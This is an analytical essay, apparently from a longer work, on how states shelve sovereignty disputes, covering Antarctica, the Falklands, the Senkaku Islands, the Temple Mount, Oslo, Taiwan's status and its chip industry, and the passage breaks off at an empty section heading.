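Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap. The United States and Russia make no claim, but each maintains it has a basis for one, according to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*. In 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of British scientists landing at Hope Bay.

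Under the first paragraph of Article IV of the 1959 treaty, which the UK Foreign Office published as *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961), a state that joins does not give up its claim to territory in Antarctica, or its basis for one, and does not have to recognize any other state's claim. Under the second paragraph, nothing done while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

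The second paragraph of Article IV is the most important because it stops new activity from strengthening a claim. In international law, a state can acquire land by governing it openly for long enough while others stay silent. Without the freeze, Britain would have to protest against every Argentine hut, and Argentina would have a reason to build more of them. Article IV removes this legal form of the bargaining problem that arises when territory is a source of power.

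The Antarctic Treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, and lets observers from the leading member states inspect any station, or any ship unloading there, at any time. It also divides one function of sovereignty, legal jurisdiction, by nationality, so observers and exchange scientists answer only to their own country's courts wherever on the continent they are. But no court can compel a party to comply, because a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every state involved agrees.

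In 1982 Britain and Argentina fought over the Falklands but not over their Antarctic claims. The last Argentine garrison to surrender was on Southern Thule, about 60 kilometres north of the Antarctic Treaty's boundary at 60 degrees south. This suggests that the treaty may have helped prevent fighting farther south, but the land there also had no permanent inhabitants to liberate or defend and little that either country could use.

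The Antarctic Treaty has been in force since June 1961 and has more than fifty parties. Since 1991 any of the leading members could have called a review conference, but none had done so by 2025. If a conference approved an amendment that did not take effect within two years, any party could give notice and leave two years later. A separate ban on mining becomes easier to amend in 2048, which may test the arrangement more severely if Antarctic oil or minerals are worth extracting by then.

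### The Falklands formula

Seven years after their war, Britain and Argentina adapted Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty to the Falklands. In their *Joint Statement of 19 October 1989*, they agreed that nothing in their talks would change either side's position on sovereignty or imply recognition of the other's. Officials call this the sovereignty umbrella. Under it, the two sides restored consular relations, lifted the remaining trade restrictions, agreed to reopen air and sea links, set up a working group on fisheries and waived claims for war damage. They resumed full diplomatic relations in February 1990.

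The formula is narrower than the Antarctic one. Article IV covers everything that anyone does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force, but the 1989 text covers only acts that carry out something agreed at the talks. It does not cover a British decision to license an oilfield on its own authority. The British delegate even announced at the Madrid meeting that Britain would widen the territorial sea around the islands from three nautical miles to twelve. The formula also did not demilitarize the area. Britain continued to exclude Argentine warships and aircraft from a zone around the islands, so the peace also rested on deterrence.

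Oil is now straining the arrangement. In 2016 the two governments agreed, under the sovereignty umbrella, to remove obstacles to the islands' economic growth, including in hydrocarbons, according to the Falkland Islands Association's *UK / Argentina* (2016). Argentina abandoned that agreement in 2023. The Sea Lion project north of the islands involves 23 wells and 35 years of production under British licences that Argentina considers illegal. Diario El Zonda's *Argentina reclamó al Reino Unido negociar soberanía y frenó el avance petrolero* reports that Argentina began arbitration on 28 September 2026 and then asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea for urgent intervention. The tribunal declined to suspend the project, according to Report's *Британия призвала Аргентину прекратить экономическое давление на Фолкленды* (2026). The British government took this as support for its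 legal position, but a refusal of interim measures does not decide the main case.

Neither Argentina nor Britain has softened its claim to the islands. In July the Argentine foreign minister, Pablo Quirno, rejected the islanders' 2013 referendum and argued that they cannot decide sovereignty, according to MercoPress' *Argentina's foreign minister calls for talks, says islanders cannot decide sovereignty* (2026). In November the British prime minister met the chair of the islands' assembly to discuss what the islands' government calls Argentine economic coercion, according to MercoPress' *Burnham and Miliband meet Falklands Legislative Assembly chair in London* (2026). The formula allowed willing governments to cooperate without settling sovereignty, but Argentine governments have been willing only some of the time.

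### Did China and Japan shelve the Senkaku dispute?

Japan controls the uninhabited Senkaku Islands, which China claims as the Diaoyu. China's white paper, in Beijing Review (2012), maintains that the two countries' leaders agreed in the 1970s to leave the question of sovereignty for later. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Senkaku Islands* (2013), denies that there was any such agreement or that there is any question of sovereignty to resolve.

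China and Japan cite different versions of a September 1972 conversation about the Senkaku/Diaoyu Islands. In the Japanese record, Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka raises the islands and Premier Zhou Enlai replies that he does not want to discuss them. In the version in China Daily (2012), Tanaka then agrees that they can talk about it some other time. In October 1978, the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping told Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda that a later generation might be wise enough to find a solution. According to the Japanese record, Fukuda did not respond. Deng then told reporters that both countries had agreed to leave the issue aside.

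The best evidence comes from British records. According to The Diplomat (2015), they describe Zenko Suzuki, the second prime minister after Fukuda, telling Margaret Thatcher that he had easily agreed with Deng to maintain the status quo, so that the issue was "effectively shelved". Suzuki had no obvious reason to invent this, but he was describing his own dealings with Deng, and the status quo left Japan in control. Both governments probably understood that they were setting the issue aside, while Japan avoided acknowledging that China had a claim.

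Japan has a good reason not to acknowledge any agreement to shelve the Senkaku Islands dispute now. In *Reflections on the Issue of the Senkaku Islands*, the Japanese official Yamagami (2016) feared that admitting a dispute would draw Japan into talks on joint development and then a chain of concessions. He also asked why China, if it had agreed to shelve the question, passed a law in 1992 that declared the islands Chinese. China similarly objects that Japan went against the agreement when it bought three of the islands from a private owner in 2012. Because there is no written agreement, nobody can establish whether either act broke a promise.

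There was pressure even during this silence. Eldridge, in Japan Review, describes armed Chinese fishing boats gathering near the islands in April 1978, six months before Deng's appeal to a wiser generation.

Little remains of the arrangement at sea. China's coast guard patrolled around the islands on 357 days in 2025, according to Fakti's *Tensions between China and Japan rise over East China Sea islands*. The Straits Times' *Japan, China trade accusations over ships near disputed islands* (2026) reports that two of its ships approached a Japanese fishing boat on 26 November 2026, the fifth such approach that year. Tokyo still encourages fishermen to stay away from the islands, a form of restraint that does not require it to admit that there is a dispute.

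### Splitting functions on the Temple Mount

After Israel captured Jerusalem's Old City in 1967, its defence minister, Moshe Dayan, left the administration of the Temple Mount, or Haram al-Sharif, to the Waqf, an Islamic trust with Jordanian backing. Israeli police took charge of security. Non-Muslims could visit but not pray there. Israel claimed sovereignty over the whole site, and Muslims rejected the claim.

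Under the arrangement, no single party had to fill every role. Jewish religious law also helped. Israel's chief rabbis told Jews not to enter the site at all, for fear that they would step on the holiest ground while ritually impure, so few observant Jews demanded to pray there. Hassner counted such remedies as failures, but this one limited the dispute for decades without resolving it.

The legal basis of the arrangement on the Temple Mount was awkward from the start. In *The Sacred Site in Civil Space*, Burgess (2004) notes that the Israeli law of June 1967 guaranteed members of different religions free access to their holy places, but in practice the state kept Jews from worshipping on the Mount, their holiest site. When Ariel Sharon, then leader of the opposition, walked onto the Mount in September 2000, he argued that the city was under Israeli sovereignty and that he needed nobody's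 permission. His visit was a public demonstration over the unsettled question of sovereignty, although he did not try to take over the site's administration. Burgess counts four deaths in the six days of rioting that followed.

The line between policing and administration is also disputed. When Israeli police entered the al-Aqsa compound to quell unrest in 2021, Israel regarded it as a security matter, while Hamas used it to justify firing rockets. The law professor Marshall Breger, writing in Moment (2021), grants that Hamas had other motives. He proposes dividing control into administration, access, prayer, security and dispute resolution. In August 2000 the legal scholar Ruth Lapidoth had offered Prime Minister Ehud Barak similar options, including a suspension of sovereignty on the Antarctic model.

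Such lists help if people object only to the other side having everything, but they help less if one of the functions is itself sacred. For example, a Jew who believes he must pray on the Mount and a Muslim who believes that Jewish prayer would desecrate it will disagree just as much when prayer is listed separately.

The prayer rule has been eroding. Itamar Ben-Gvir, the minister responsible for Israel's police, led Jewish prayers at the site in August 2025, while Netanyahu's office insisted that the status quo had not changed. Both sides still invoke the arrangement, but they increasingly disagree about what it means.

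### What Oslo postponed

In September 1993 Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization agreed on Palestinian self-government for an interim period of five years. They left Jerusalem, refugees, settlements, security arrangements and borders for later talks. A second agreement in 1995 divided the administration of the West Bank. The new Palestinian Authority ran civil affairs and policing in the main cities but only civil affairs in most villages, and Israel kept control of about 60 per cent of the land.

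The negotiators also agreed that interim arrangements would not prejudice the final outcome and that neither side would change the status of the West Bank or Gaza in the meantime. Palestinians argued that building settlements broke this rule. Israel replied that houses did not alter the territory's legal status. Between 1993 and 2000 the number of settlers in the West Bank, excluding East Jerusalem, rose from about 110,000 to about 190,000, and the clause on legal status did not make them easier to move.

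Israelis complained that they were handing over land in return for security they were not getting. Hamas suicide bombers killed scores of people while the talks continued. Each side was making concessions that would be hard to reverse, without being sure the other would reciprocate later. Postponing the largest issues made this commitment problem worse because it left both sides free to prepare for a confrontation over them.

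The agreement also set a deadline of May 1999 for the end of the interim period, so both leaderships would have to defend their decisions on Jerusalem and refugees to publics they had not prepared for compromise. At Camp David in July 2000 they tried to settle everything at once and failed. A violent uprising began after Sharon's visit to the Mount that September.

Postponement still helped, since the parties could hardly have signed in 1993 if they had needed to agree on Jerusalem first. The Palestinian Authority also still exists, more than a quarter of a century after the interim period was due to end. But an interim government with no final agreement in sight falls well short of what either side intended.

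### Why some arrangements last

These cases differ most in how much a party could gain by changing the situation on the ground. A new hut in Antarctica is expensive and brings its owner almost nothing, whereas a new West Bank settlement creates homes, voters and an obstacle to withdrawal. The Falklands formula worked better before oil companies were ready to drill.

For such an agreement to hold, breaches also have to be visible. Suppose a unilateral step is worth 0.1 to A, and B will respond to a breach by ending other cooperation that is worth 0.15 to A. If B is certain to recognize the breach, A does better to hold back. If there is only an even chance that B will, A's expected loss is 0.075, which is less than the gain, so A does better to take the step. Inspectors in Antarctica can find a missile battery, and anyone could see the houses being built in the West Bank. But the parties to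 Oslo had never agreed that building houses was a breach, which had much the same effect as if the houses had been hidden.

Domestic audiences can force a government to answer the sovereignty question that an agreement was meant to leave open. The Japanese government bought the three islands in 2012 partly to stop Tokyo's nationalist governor from buying them, and Chinese crowds took the purchase as an affront. Few voters press their government to prove that it owns a glacier. Argentina is an intermediate case. E-International Relations' *Argentine Territorial Nationalism in an Era of Trump and Milei* describes decades of maps and schoolbooks that keep the Falklands in public view. President Javier Milei revived the claim in September, as ABC News' *What to know about UK-controlled Falkland Islands after Argentina's president stakes claim* (2026) reports, though Argentina has so far pursued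 it through courts and sanctions.

Six cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes. Governments may also find it easiest to leave a claim open when they would not have fought for it anyway, so Antarctica's long peace is weak evidence that the same clause would work in Jerusalem. The Falklands are a better test because Britain and Argentina had already fought over them.

### The case against delay

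Critics of these agreements object that claims may harden while nobody is discussing them, as Hassner argued about ageing disputes. Argentina wrote its claim to the Falkland Islands into its constitution in 1994, five years after agreeing with Britain to set the sovereignty question aside.

Power can also shift. When Deng proposed waiting, China was poor and had few ships to send. Yamagami notes that China's official military spending rose more than fivefold in the decade before he wrote, and by 2012 was about 1.7 times Japan's. Outside support can change as well. 24 Chasa's *Аржентина иска възобновяване на преговорите за Фолкландските острови* reports that news emerged in April 2026 of an internal Pentagon email suggesting that the United States might reconsider its position on the Falklands to punish Britain over the Iran war, and that Argentina again offered to reopen talks. A state that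 expects to grow much weaker may prefer to fight now, even if an agreement has frozen both sides' legal claims.

Much of this applies to final settlements too. A country strong enough to reopen a shelved claim may also be strong enough to break a border treaty. Delay is worse than a settlement only if a settlement could have been reached and would have been harder to undo. It might have been harder to undo because other states would defend a recognized border, or because the claimant's own public would have stopped expecting the land back. When the real alternative is war, even a temporary arrangement prevents the destruction the war would have caused.

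Attachment to a territory can also fade while its sovereignty is unsettled. In 1970 West Germany accepted the Oder-Neisse line as Poland's western border, but maintained that it could not bind a future united Germany. By the time a united Germany confirmed the border in 1990, only a minority of Germans still objected. The delay helped because Poland already controlled the land and had resettled it, Germany had no prospect of retaking it, and West German voters had prospered without it.

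## Unification with Taiwan and the legitimacy of the Chinese Communist Party

Most Germans eventually stopped wanting their eastern lands back, but the Chinese government has kept reminding its citizens of Taiwan, an island of 23 million people that the Communist Party has never ruled. The losing side in the Chinese civil war retreated there in 1949, and Taiwan has had its own government, army and currency ever since.

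Calling unification a sacred stake for Beijing may mean that China's leaders would refuse to trade it for any benefit, that the Chinese public would refuse, or that the Party would lose its claim to rule if it conceded the island, regardless of how much anyone privately values it. The third would be a political penalty, like the ones in the running example, rather than a sacred value.

### What Beijing's texts rule out

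Article 2 of the Anti-Secession Law, which the National People's Congress adopted in March 2005, states that China's sovereignty and territorial integrity "brook no division" (National People's Congress, 2005). Under Article 8, the state must use "non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession in fact, if major incidents occur that would lead to secession, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are "completely exhausted" (JURIST, *Anti-Secession Law*, 2005). The government and the military leadership decide when a condition is met. Because the law sets no date, they could invoke the last condition to justify a war next year or never.

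The law is also flexible about the form of unification. It lets Taiwan keep a different system with a high degree of autonomy and allows talks in stages, on an equal footing, about the political status of the authorities in Taipei. Under the law, both the mainland and Taiwan "belong to one China", but the law does not equate that China with the People's Republic.

Beijing's terms have become harsher since 1981, when it offered to let Taiwan keep its own armed forces. Its white papers of 1993 and 2000 promised to send no troops or administrators to the island. *The Taiwan Question and China's Reunification in the New Era* (2022), by the Taiwan Affairs Office and State Council Information Office, omits that promise. According to People's Daily Online's *China issues white paper on Taiwan question, envisioning new SAR after reunification* (2022), Taiwan would become a special administrative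 region, like Hong Kong, with autonomy only if China's "sovereignty, security and development interests" were guaranteed. In the 2022 white paper, Beijing still prefers a peaceful route and reserves the option of using force.

Xi Jinping has made unification more urgent but has not set a deadline. He has said since 2013 that the two sides cannot pass the problem down from generation to generation, and he ties unification to the "national rejuvenation" that the Party aims to complete by 2049. But when he warned President Trump in May 2026 that mishandling Taiwan could bring "clashes and even conflicts", it was Taiwanese independence that he called incompatible with peace, as WXXI News' *China's leader warns Trump that differences over Taiwan could lead to a clash* (2026) reports. Across two decades of texts, the date for unification and the proposed form of rule have changed, but the insistence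 that Taiwan must not become a separate state has remained.

### Mao's hundred years

The Party has not always claimed that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China. In 1936 Mao Zedong told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Communists would help Koreans win independence from Japan, and that the same applied to Taiwan, then also a Japanese colony. Mao may have meant only independence from Japan, but he treated Taiwan the same way as Korea, which China does not claim. The Party adopted its present claim only in the 1940s.

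The party's leaders were patient about unification. In October 1975 Mao told Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, that he would not want Taiwan if the United States handed it over right away, because it was full of counter-revolutionaries, but that in a hundred years China would want it and would fight for it. The remark is consistent with the view that Taiwan is sacred to Chinese leaders, since they can postpone taking back something sacred without agreeing to give it up, but not with the idea that they cannot tolerate the island's separation.

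One test of whether Chinese leaders hold Taiwan sacred is whether they have given up anything valuable to avoid consenting to its separation. In 1971 the United States proposed that both Chinese governments sit in the United Nations. Beijing, which had been outside the organization for 22 years, announced that it would refuse a seat on those terms. This looks like a refusal to trade a sacred claim for a practical gain, but it was also sound bargaining, because more members of the General Assembly had voted for Beijing's side than against it the year before. That October the Assembly gave Beijing China's seat and expelled Taipei's delegates.

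China's other territorial disputes show that the Party has no general rule against giving up land. In *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008), the political scientist Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and found that China had offered compromises in 17 of them, usually accepting less than half of the contested land. It eventually took about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed from Tajikistan. Fravel found that Chinese leaders tended to concede when they faced trouble at home, such as the Tibetan revolt of 1959, and needed neighbours to help secure the frontier.

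This evidence supports both sides of the argument. If most of the disputes ended in a division or an offer of one, "brook no division" cannot describe Chinese practice. But Fravel found no compromise over sovereignty in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, the three he classed as homeland disputes. Beijing took the same approach to Hong Kong as in its texts on Taiwan. It tolerated British rule until 1997 and promised fifty years of autonomy afterwards, but would not discuss leaving sovereignty with Britain.

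### What mainland Chinese tell pollsters

Early surveys of the mainland public differed widely on support for using force against Taiwan. A 2013 survey in ten large cities found 6 per cent in favour, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Reunification by force*, and a 2016 online survey found 85.1 per cent. Taiwan Insight's *Support for Armed Unification with Taiwan among Chinese Urbanites* (2021) suggests that the first figure counted only people who wanted to attack as soon as possible, and that the second came from a biased sample.

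Liu and Li (2023), in *Assessing Public Support for (Non-)Peaceful Unification with Taiwan*, improved on this by asking about five policies separately. They surveyed 1,824 people online in late 2020 and early 2021. Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang (2024), in *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, asked 3,193 people about the same policies in June 2023. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan*, surveyed 1,428 people in the summer of 2025 and 2,506 between October 2025 and 1 January 2026. All these surveys used quotas to include different ages and regions, though the first two overrepresented educated people.

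| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Li, 2020–21 | Accept a war to take back Taiwan entirely | 55% |
| Aksoy and colleagues, 2023 | Approve an outright invasion | 58% |
| Zeller and colleagues, summer 2025 | Taiwan should not be unified by force under any circumstances | 51% agree, 29% disagree |
| Zeller and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | The same | 38% agree, 45–47% disagree |
| Zeller and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | Support a full-scale attack if Taiwan declares independence | 32% |

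In the 2020–21 survey, only 22 per cent of respondents accepted an arrangement in which both sides govern themselves and unification need not be the final outcome, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Lee (2023) reports in *Solving the Taiwan Issue* that over 70 per cent rejected it. Yet only about one respondent in a hundred rejected everything except war. Waiting while China grew stronger, until Taiwan sought unification by itself, was about as popular as invading. Like the official texts, the public seems firm on the final outcome but flexible about when and how to reach it.

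None of these surveys asked whether any benefit could be large enough to justify letting Taiwan go, so nobody knows how many of that 70 per cent are moral absolutists. Fang and Li's survey in China suggests that a belief in historical ownership makes people less willing to compromise over land. Mainland Chinese also cite history when explaining why Taiwan matters. In the winter of 2025–26, 80 per cent of respondents said that unification would resolve a long-standing historical issue, while only 45 per cent cited the island's semiconductors.

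Support for using force against Taiwan varies with the expected consequences. Liu and Li found less support among people who expected high economic costs, many deaths or American intervention. In experiments by Aksoy and colleagues, reading a news item about Russia's war in Ukraine raised support for force by about eight percentage points, and adding a report of Western military aid to Ukraine removed much of the increase. These findings are consistent with people judging a war by its prospects, but they provide little evidence about whether those people would agree to give up the claim to Taiwan.

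The apparently large drop in opposition to force between the two waves of 2025 is hard to interpret because the first was a pilot and the second introduced the question with an explicit option to neither agree nor disagree. The fall in support for a full-scale attack, from 55 or 58 per cent to 32 per cent, is even harder to interpret because the later respondents were judging responses to a declaration of independence and could also choose something milder. Among them, 81 per cent supported limited operations against islands that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast, such as Kinmen and Matsu.

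### Fear of answering

Respondents in China may also give the safe answer. Research described in China Leadership Monitor estimates that roughly 10 per cent of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their views of the regime in a survey. If a tenth of the sample had hidden a willingness to let Taiwan go, more than 60 per cent would still have sincerely rejected the idea. However, the estimate does not cover views on unification, which may be more sensitive than other subjects.

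Some people do seem to depart from the official line. In the summer of 2025, 51 per cent of respondents said that Taiwan should never be unified by force, which contradicts Article 8. CSIS's *Public Opinion in China* reports that urban Chinese hold more liberal views than their government does and are willing to share them.

Refusals to answer may make the survey results too hawkish. Women, the less educated, rural residents and people outside the Party are the most likely to leave sensitive questions blank, and in a 2019 survey described by the East Asian Institute (2022), they were also less supportive of armed unification. Men, Party members and people with high incomes were more supportive, and in the winter of 2025–26 only a quarter of the highest earners ruled out force completely. Officials who judge public opinion by the people around them will probably overestimate support for force.

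### Would the Party fall?

According to the legitimacy argument, the Party no longer offers its citizens revolution, so it bases its right to rule partly on having ended the "century of humiliation" by foreign powers. Japan took Taiwan during that century, in 1895. On this view, a leader who accepted Taiwan's permanent loss would be admitting that the Party had failed by its own standard, and rivals inside the Party could use this to remove him.

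Some evidence suggests that losing Taiwan could threaten the Party's rule. Aksoy and colleagues cite studies in which Chinese leaders suffer a backlash for unpopular foreign policies. They also cite the anger in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan despite Beijing's warnings and many Chinese thought the army's response was weak. But the anger passed without any visible threat to Xi. Fravel's finding that insecure leaders made more concessions also suggests that the Party can survive giving up land, at least land that few citizens have heard of. Direct evidence may be impossible to get, because no pollster in China could ask whether the Party would deserve to fall if it lost Taiwan. The winter survey deliberately avoided domestic policy, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war*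 (2026).

Even if the argument is right, it predicts something other than a rush to war. Suppose China is state A in the running example, with a 0.6 chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the stake's value, and its leaders value staying in power at five times the stake. Conceding Taiwan's independence would raise their risk of losing power by 10 percentage points, and defeat in a war would raise it by 30. Then

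conceding is worth 0 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.5, and

fighting is worth 0.48 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 5 = −0.12.

They would rather fight than concede. But if they can leave the question open without political damage, waiting is worth at least 0, and they will prefer it to either fighting or conceding. On these invented figures, a Party that fears for its rule goes to war only when someone takes away the option of waiting, for example by declaring Taiwan independent. Article 8 provides for force in roughly these circumstances.

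### The refusal on the other side

Most Taiwanese voters do not want what Beijing is offering. Only 7.4 per cent supported unification in December 2023, according to National Chengchi University polling cited in Pacific Forum's *The 16th Straits Forum* (2024). In the same university's surveys, the share who call themselves only Taiwanese, rather than Chinese or both, rose from about 18 per cent in 1992 to over 60 per cent. In January 2019, 80.9 per cent of the public rejected "one country, two systems", the formula under which Hong Kong returned to China, as did 64.7 per cent of supporters of the Kuomintang, the party friendliest to Beijing (Taipei Times, 2019).

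Taiwanese opposition to unification is partly conditional. In surveys cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Taiwan Opinion Polling on Unification with China*, almost half of KMT supporters accepted unification if China and Taiwan became economically, socially and politically alike, but only a quarter did if the differences remained.

In April 2022, Pan, Kastner and Pearson, in *Is China-Taiwan Rapprochement Possible?*, showed 2,905 Taiwanese a series of hypothetical peace agreements with randomly chosen concessions. They left out unification because most respondents would have found it unrealistic.

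| Taiwan's concessions | China's concessions | Estimated support |
|---|---|---|
| Renounce independence, recognize one China, buy fewer American arms, admit Chinese investment | None | 24.4% |
| Recognize that both sides belong to one China | Buy more Taiwanese exports | 40.5% |
| Buy fewer American arms | Buy more Taiwanese exports | 49.4% |
| Renounce independence | Pledge not to use force, pull back fighter jets and missiles, buy more exports | 52.6% |
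| None | All of the above, plus support for Taiwan in international organizations | 66.9% |

Recognizing one China reduced support for an agreement by 12 percentage points, and renouncing independence reduced it by 10. Chinese trade concessions did not significantly raise or lower support. About a third of respondents rejected even the deal that required no concessions from Taiwan. Pan and colleagues attribute this largely to partisanship, because voters associate peace agreements with the KMT.

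They attribute the wider deadlock to commitment problems. A Taiwanese president cannot bind the next one, Beijing's treatment of Hong Kong has made its promises of autonomy less credible, and an agreement might weaken American backing and so leave Taiwan facing new demands. This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit well with the finding that American endorsement did not raise support for the agreements. Endorsement should have reassured people who feared losing American backing.

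Most Taiwanese prefer the status quo. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Shared Confidence, Diverging Expectations in the Taiwan Strait*, 73 per cent favoured it and only 16 per cent wanted to move towards independence at the risk of war. Few Taiwanese are therefore asking Beijing for formal consent to separation, which its texts forbid it to give. Beijing has so far been able to avoid insisting on unification, which Taiwanese would refuse.

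### Three ways of not answering

Deliberately vague statements have kept the question of Taiwan's status open. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged that "all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait" held that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. Washington did not challenge that position, but it did not endorse it either. The sentence was a fair account of what the governments in Beijing and Taipei said in 1972, when Taiwan was under martial law and nobody there could safely disagree. It does not describe the views of Taiwan's voters today.

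The 1992 Consensus is the name politicians later gave to the outcome of a meeting between representatives of the two sides. In the KMT's version, both accept that there is one China but differ over what it means. The Democratic Progressive Party, which has governed Taiwan since 2016, denies that there was any consensus. The phrase was useful despite this dispute. Under President Ma Ying-jeou, who accepted it, the two sides opened direct flights and signed more than twenty agreements between 2008 and 2016. Beijing ended official dialogue when Ma's successor would not endorse it.

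In January 2019 Xi linked the "1992 Consensus" to unification under "one country, two systems", which harmed the phrase more than the DPP had. It became hard for a Taiwanese voter to accept the consensus without seeming to accept unification on those terms. The phrase is still somewhat ambiguous, though. Brookings' *Will Taiwanese accept Xi Jinping's version of one China* finds that 41 per cent of respondents, and 82 per cent of those aligned with the KMT, support the slogan "1992 Consensus, oppose Taiwanese independence", and suggests that some see it as a way to steady relations without endorsing Beijing's plans.

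The third device, strategic ambiguity, is the United States' refusal to say in advance whether it would fight for Taiwan. It is meant to deter both sides. Suppose China would win with probability 0.9 if Taiwan fought alone and 0.3 if the United States intervened. If both governments put the odds of intervention at even, Beijing would estimate its chance of winning at 0.6 and Taipei would estimate its own at 0.4, which discourages Taipei from declaring independence.

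But ambiguity is also deliberately created private information, so Beijing and Taipei may guess differently about whether the United States would intervene. If Beijing puts the chance of intervention at 20 per cent and Taipei puts it at 90 per cent, China estimates its probability of winning at 0.78 and Taiwan estimates its own at 0.64. These sum to 1.42, above the limit of 1.25 for a bargaining range in the running example. The Chicago Council's figures give some reason to worry about such a gap, since 51 per cent of Taiwanese expect the United States to send troops against an invasion, while 43 per cent of Americans favour doing so.

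Presidents have strained the policy in different ways. Joe Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan, while his aides repeatedly said the policy had not changed. Trump has returned to vagueness. Asked in November 2025 about a possible attack, he said Xi "understands the answer to that", according to NDTV Profit's *Xi Presses Trump On Taiwan Amid Spat With Japan, China Says*.

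### Summits and an election in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The dispute over Taiwan is now partly about wording. Washington has long said that it "does not support" Taiwanese independence, and Beijing wants it to say that it "opposes" independence. After the Shenzhen meeting, Chinese state media reported that Trump had used the existing wording, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*. The White House had not published its own account when Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* appeared. Xi asked the United States to do the "right thing" on Taiwan and in effect argued for further delay, saying that the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve at once, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026).

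Other signs are less reassuring. Zeller and colleagues note that Washington announced an $11.5 billion arms package in December 2025, then held it back before the first summit. Beijing might take this as evidence that Washington would bargain over Taiwan's defence. In February and March, Chinese foreign affairs journals carried a debate over whether this was the "best window" for taking the island by force.

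In the local elections of 28 November, the DPP went from controlling five of Taiwan's 22 cities and counties to ten, while the KMT won eleven and kept Taipei. Outlook India's *‘Taiwan Reunification Cannot Be Stopped’* (2026) reports that Beijing replied that no change in Taiwanese politics could stop the "historical trend" towards unification, and that Taipei invited it to talk to the elected government with "no preconditions and equal dignity". RUSI's *Taiwan’s Local Election is Bad News for Beijing* describes the result as a challenge to China's efforts to stop the island drifting towards permanent separation. But according to Fakti.bg's *China* (2026), the campaign was mostly about water safety, school meals and transport, and 71.8 per cent of Taiwanese still supported the status quo in a government poll that month. The presidential election of January 2028 will be a better test of whether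 Beijing can still hope to achieve unification by waiting for a friendlier government.

### Strategy, nationalism or principle

Beijing also has strategic reasons to want Taiwan. The island lies in a chain that closes off China's coast from the open Pacific, and a hostile power there could threaten Chinese ports and submarines. These concerns explain Beijing's fury over American arms sales, as well as Mao's patience in the 1970s, when he needed the United States against the Soviet Union. A government with purely strategic aims ought to be interested in an independent Taiwan that was neutral and had no American weapons, yet no Chinese leader has publicly offered to accept one. A commitment problem can explain this in strategic terms, because Taiwan could later abandon its neutrality.

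A nationalist explanation, along the lines of Goddard's argument, is that after decades of teaching its citizens that Taiwan must return, the Party can no longer say otherwise. This fits China's willingness to compromise over the mountains of Tajikistan but not over Taiwan. It fits 1971 less well, when Mao had little to fear from public opinion but still would not accept a second China in the United Nations. The civil war probably mattered more then, because the government in Taipei still claimed to be the rightful ruler of all China.

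China's leaders may well refuse on principle to consent to Taiwan's separation, but their other demands have grown with their power, as they would in an ordinary negotiation. If Beijing regarded the principle of one China as sacred and cared about little else, Taiwan's acceptance of it should have been enough. In 1981 it nearly was, and Beijing would have let the island keep its army. By 2022 Beijing no longer promised to keep its own troops out. The protests in Hong Kong may have led it to distrust autonomy, but Taiwan could accept the principle without Chinese troops on the island.

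## Taiwan's chip industry as a stake in the dispute

China claimed Taiwan decades before the island had an advanced chip industry. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, was founded in 1987. Its factories therefore cannot explain Beijing's claim, but they have added a second stake to the dispute, at least part of which governments can divide.

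A government that wants Taiwan's chip industry might want the chips, the factories, the know-how to run them or the power to deny chips to others. Each of these aims would need a different kind of bargain.

### Dividing chips and dividing factories

Chips are the easiest part of the industry to divide. TSMC's customers already divide its output by contract, and the price affects how much each one orders. Governments can also divide chips by quota. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* sets out the terms of a deal that the United States and Taiwan signed in January 2026. While a Taiwanese company is building chip plants in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the plants' planned capacity free of any future chip duties. After construction, the limit is 1.5 times the plants' capacity.

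Suppose a company completes an American plant that makes 100,000 wafers a month, the discs that manufacturers cut into chips, and sells them all in the United States. It can import another 150,000 a month from Taiwan duty-free, or 1.5 times the plant's output. If it imports the full amount, the American plant would supply 40 per cent of its American sales. The negotiators could just as easily have chosen a ratio of 1.4 or 1.6.

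Factories are harder to share because somebody has to run them. Investors can split the ownership, as in Germany, where TSMC holds 70 per cent of a joint venture and three European companies hold 10 per cent each, but they still have to agree on an operator. Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs* describes a disagreement over who would run Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip complex. Musk said his companies would operate it, while TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that "the fab has got to be run by TSMC". Hostile governments would have far more trouble sharing a plant, and whichever had troops at the site would control it regardless of who owned the shares.

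Several countries share the power to deny China advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American and Japanese suppliers are also hard to replace. Taiwan could not guarantee China a supply without these companies' cooperation. But Taiwan has begun to bargain over its own share of this power. Its economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, plans to criminalize shipping restricted AI hardware to China and links the new controls to commitments in a trade agreement with Washington, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*.

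### Where the plants are

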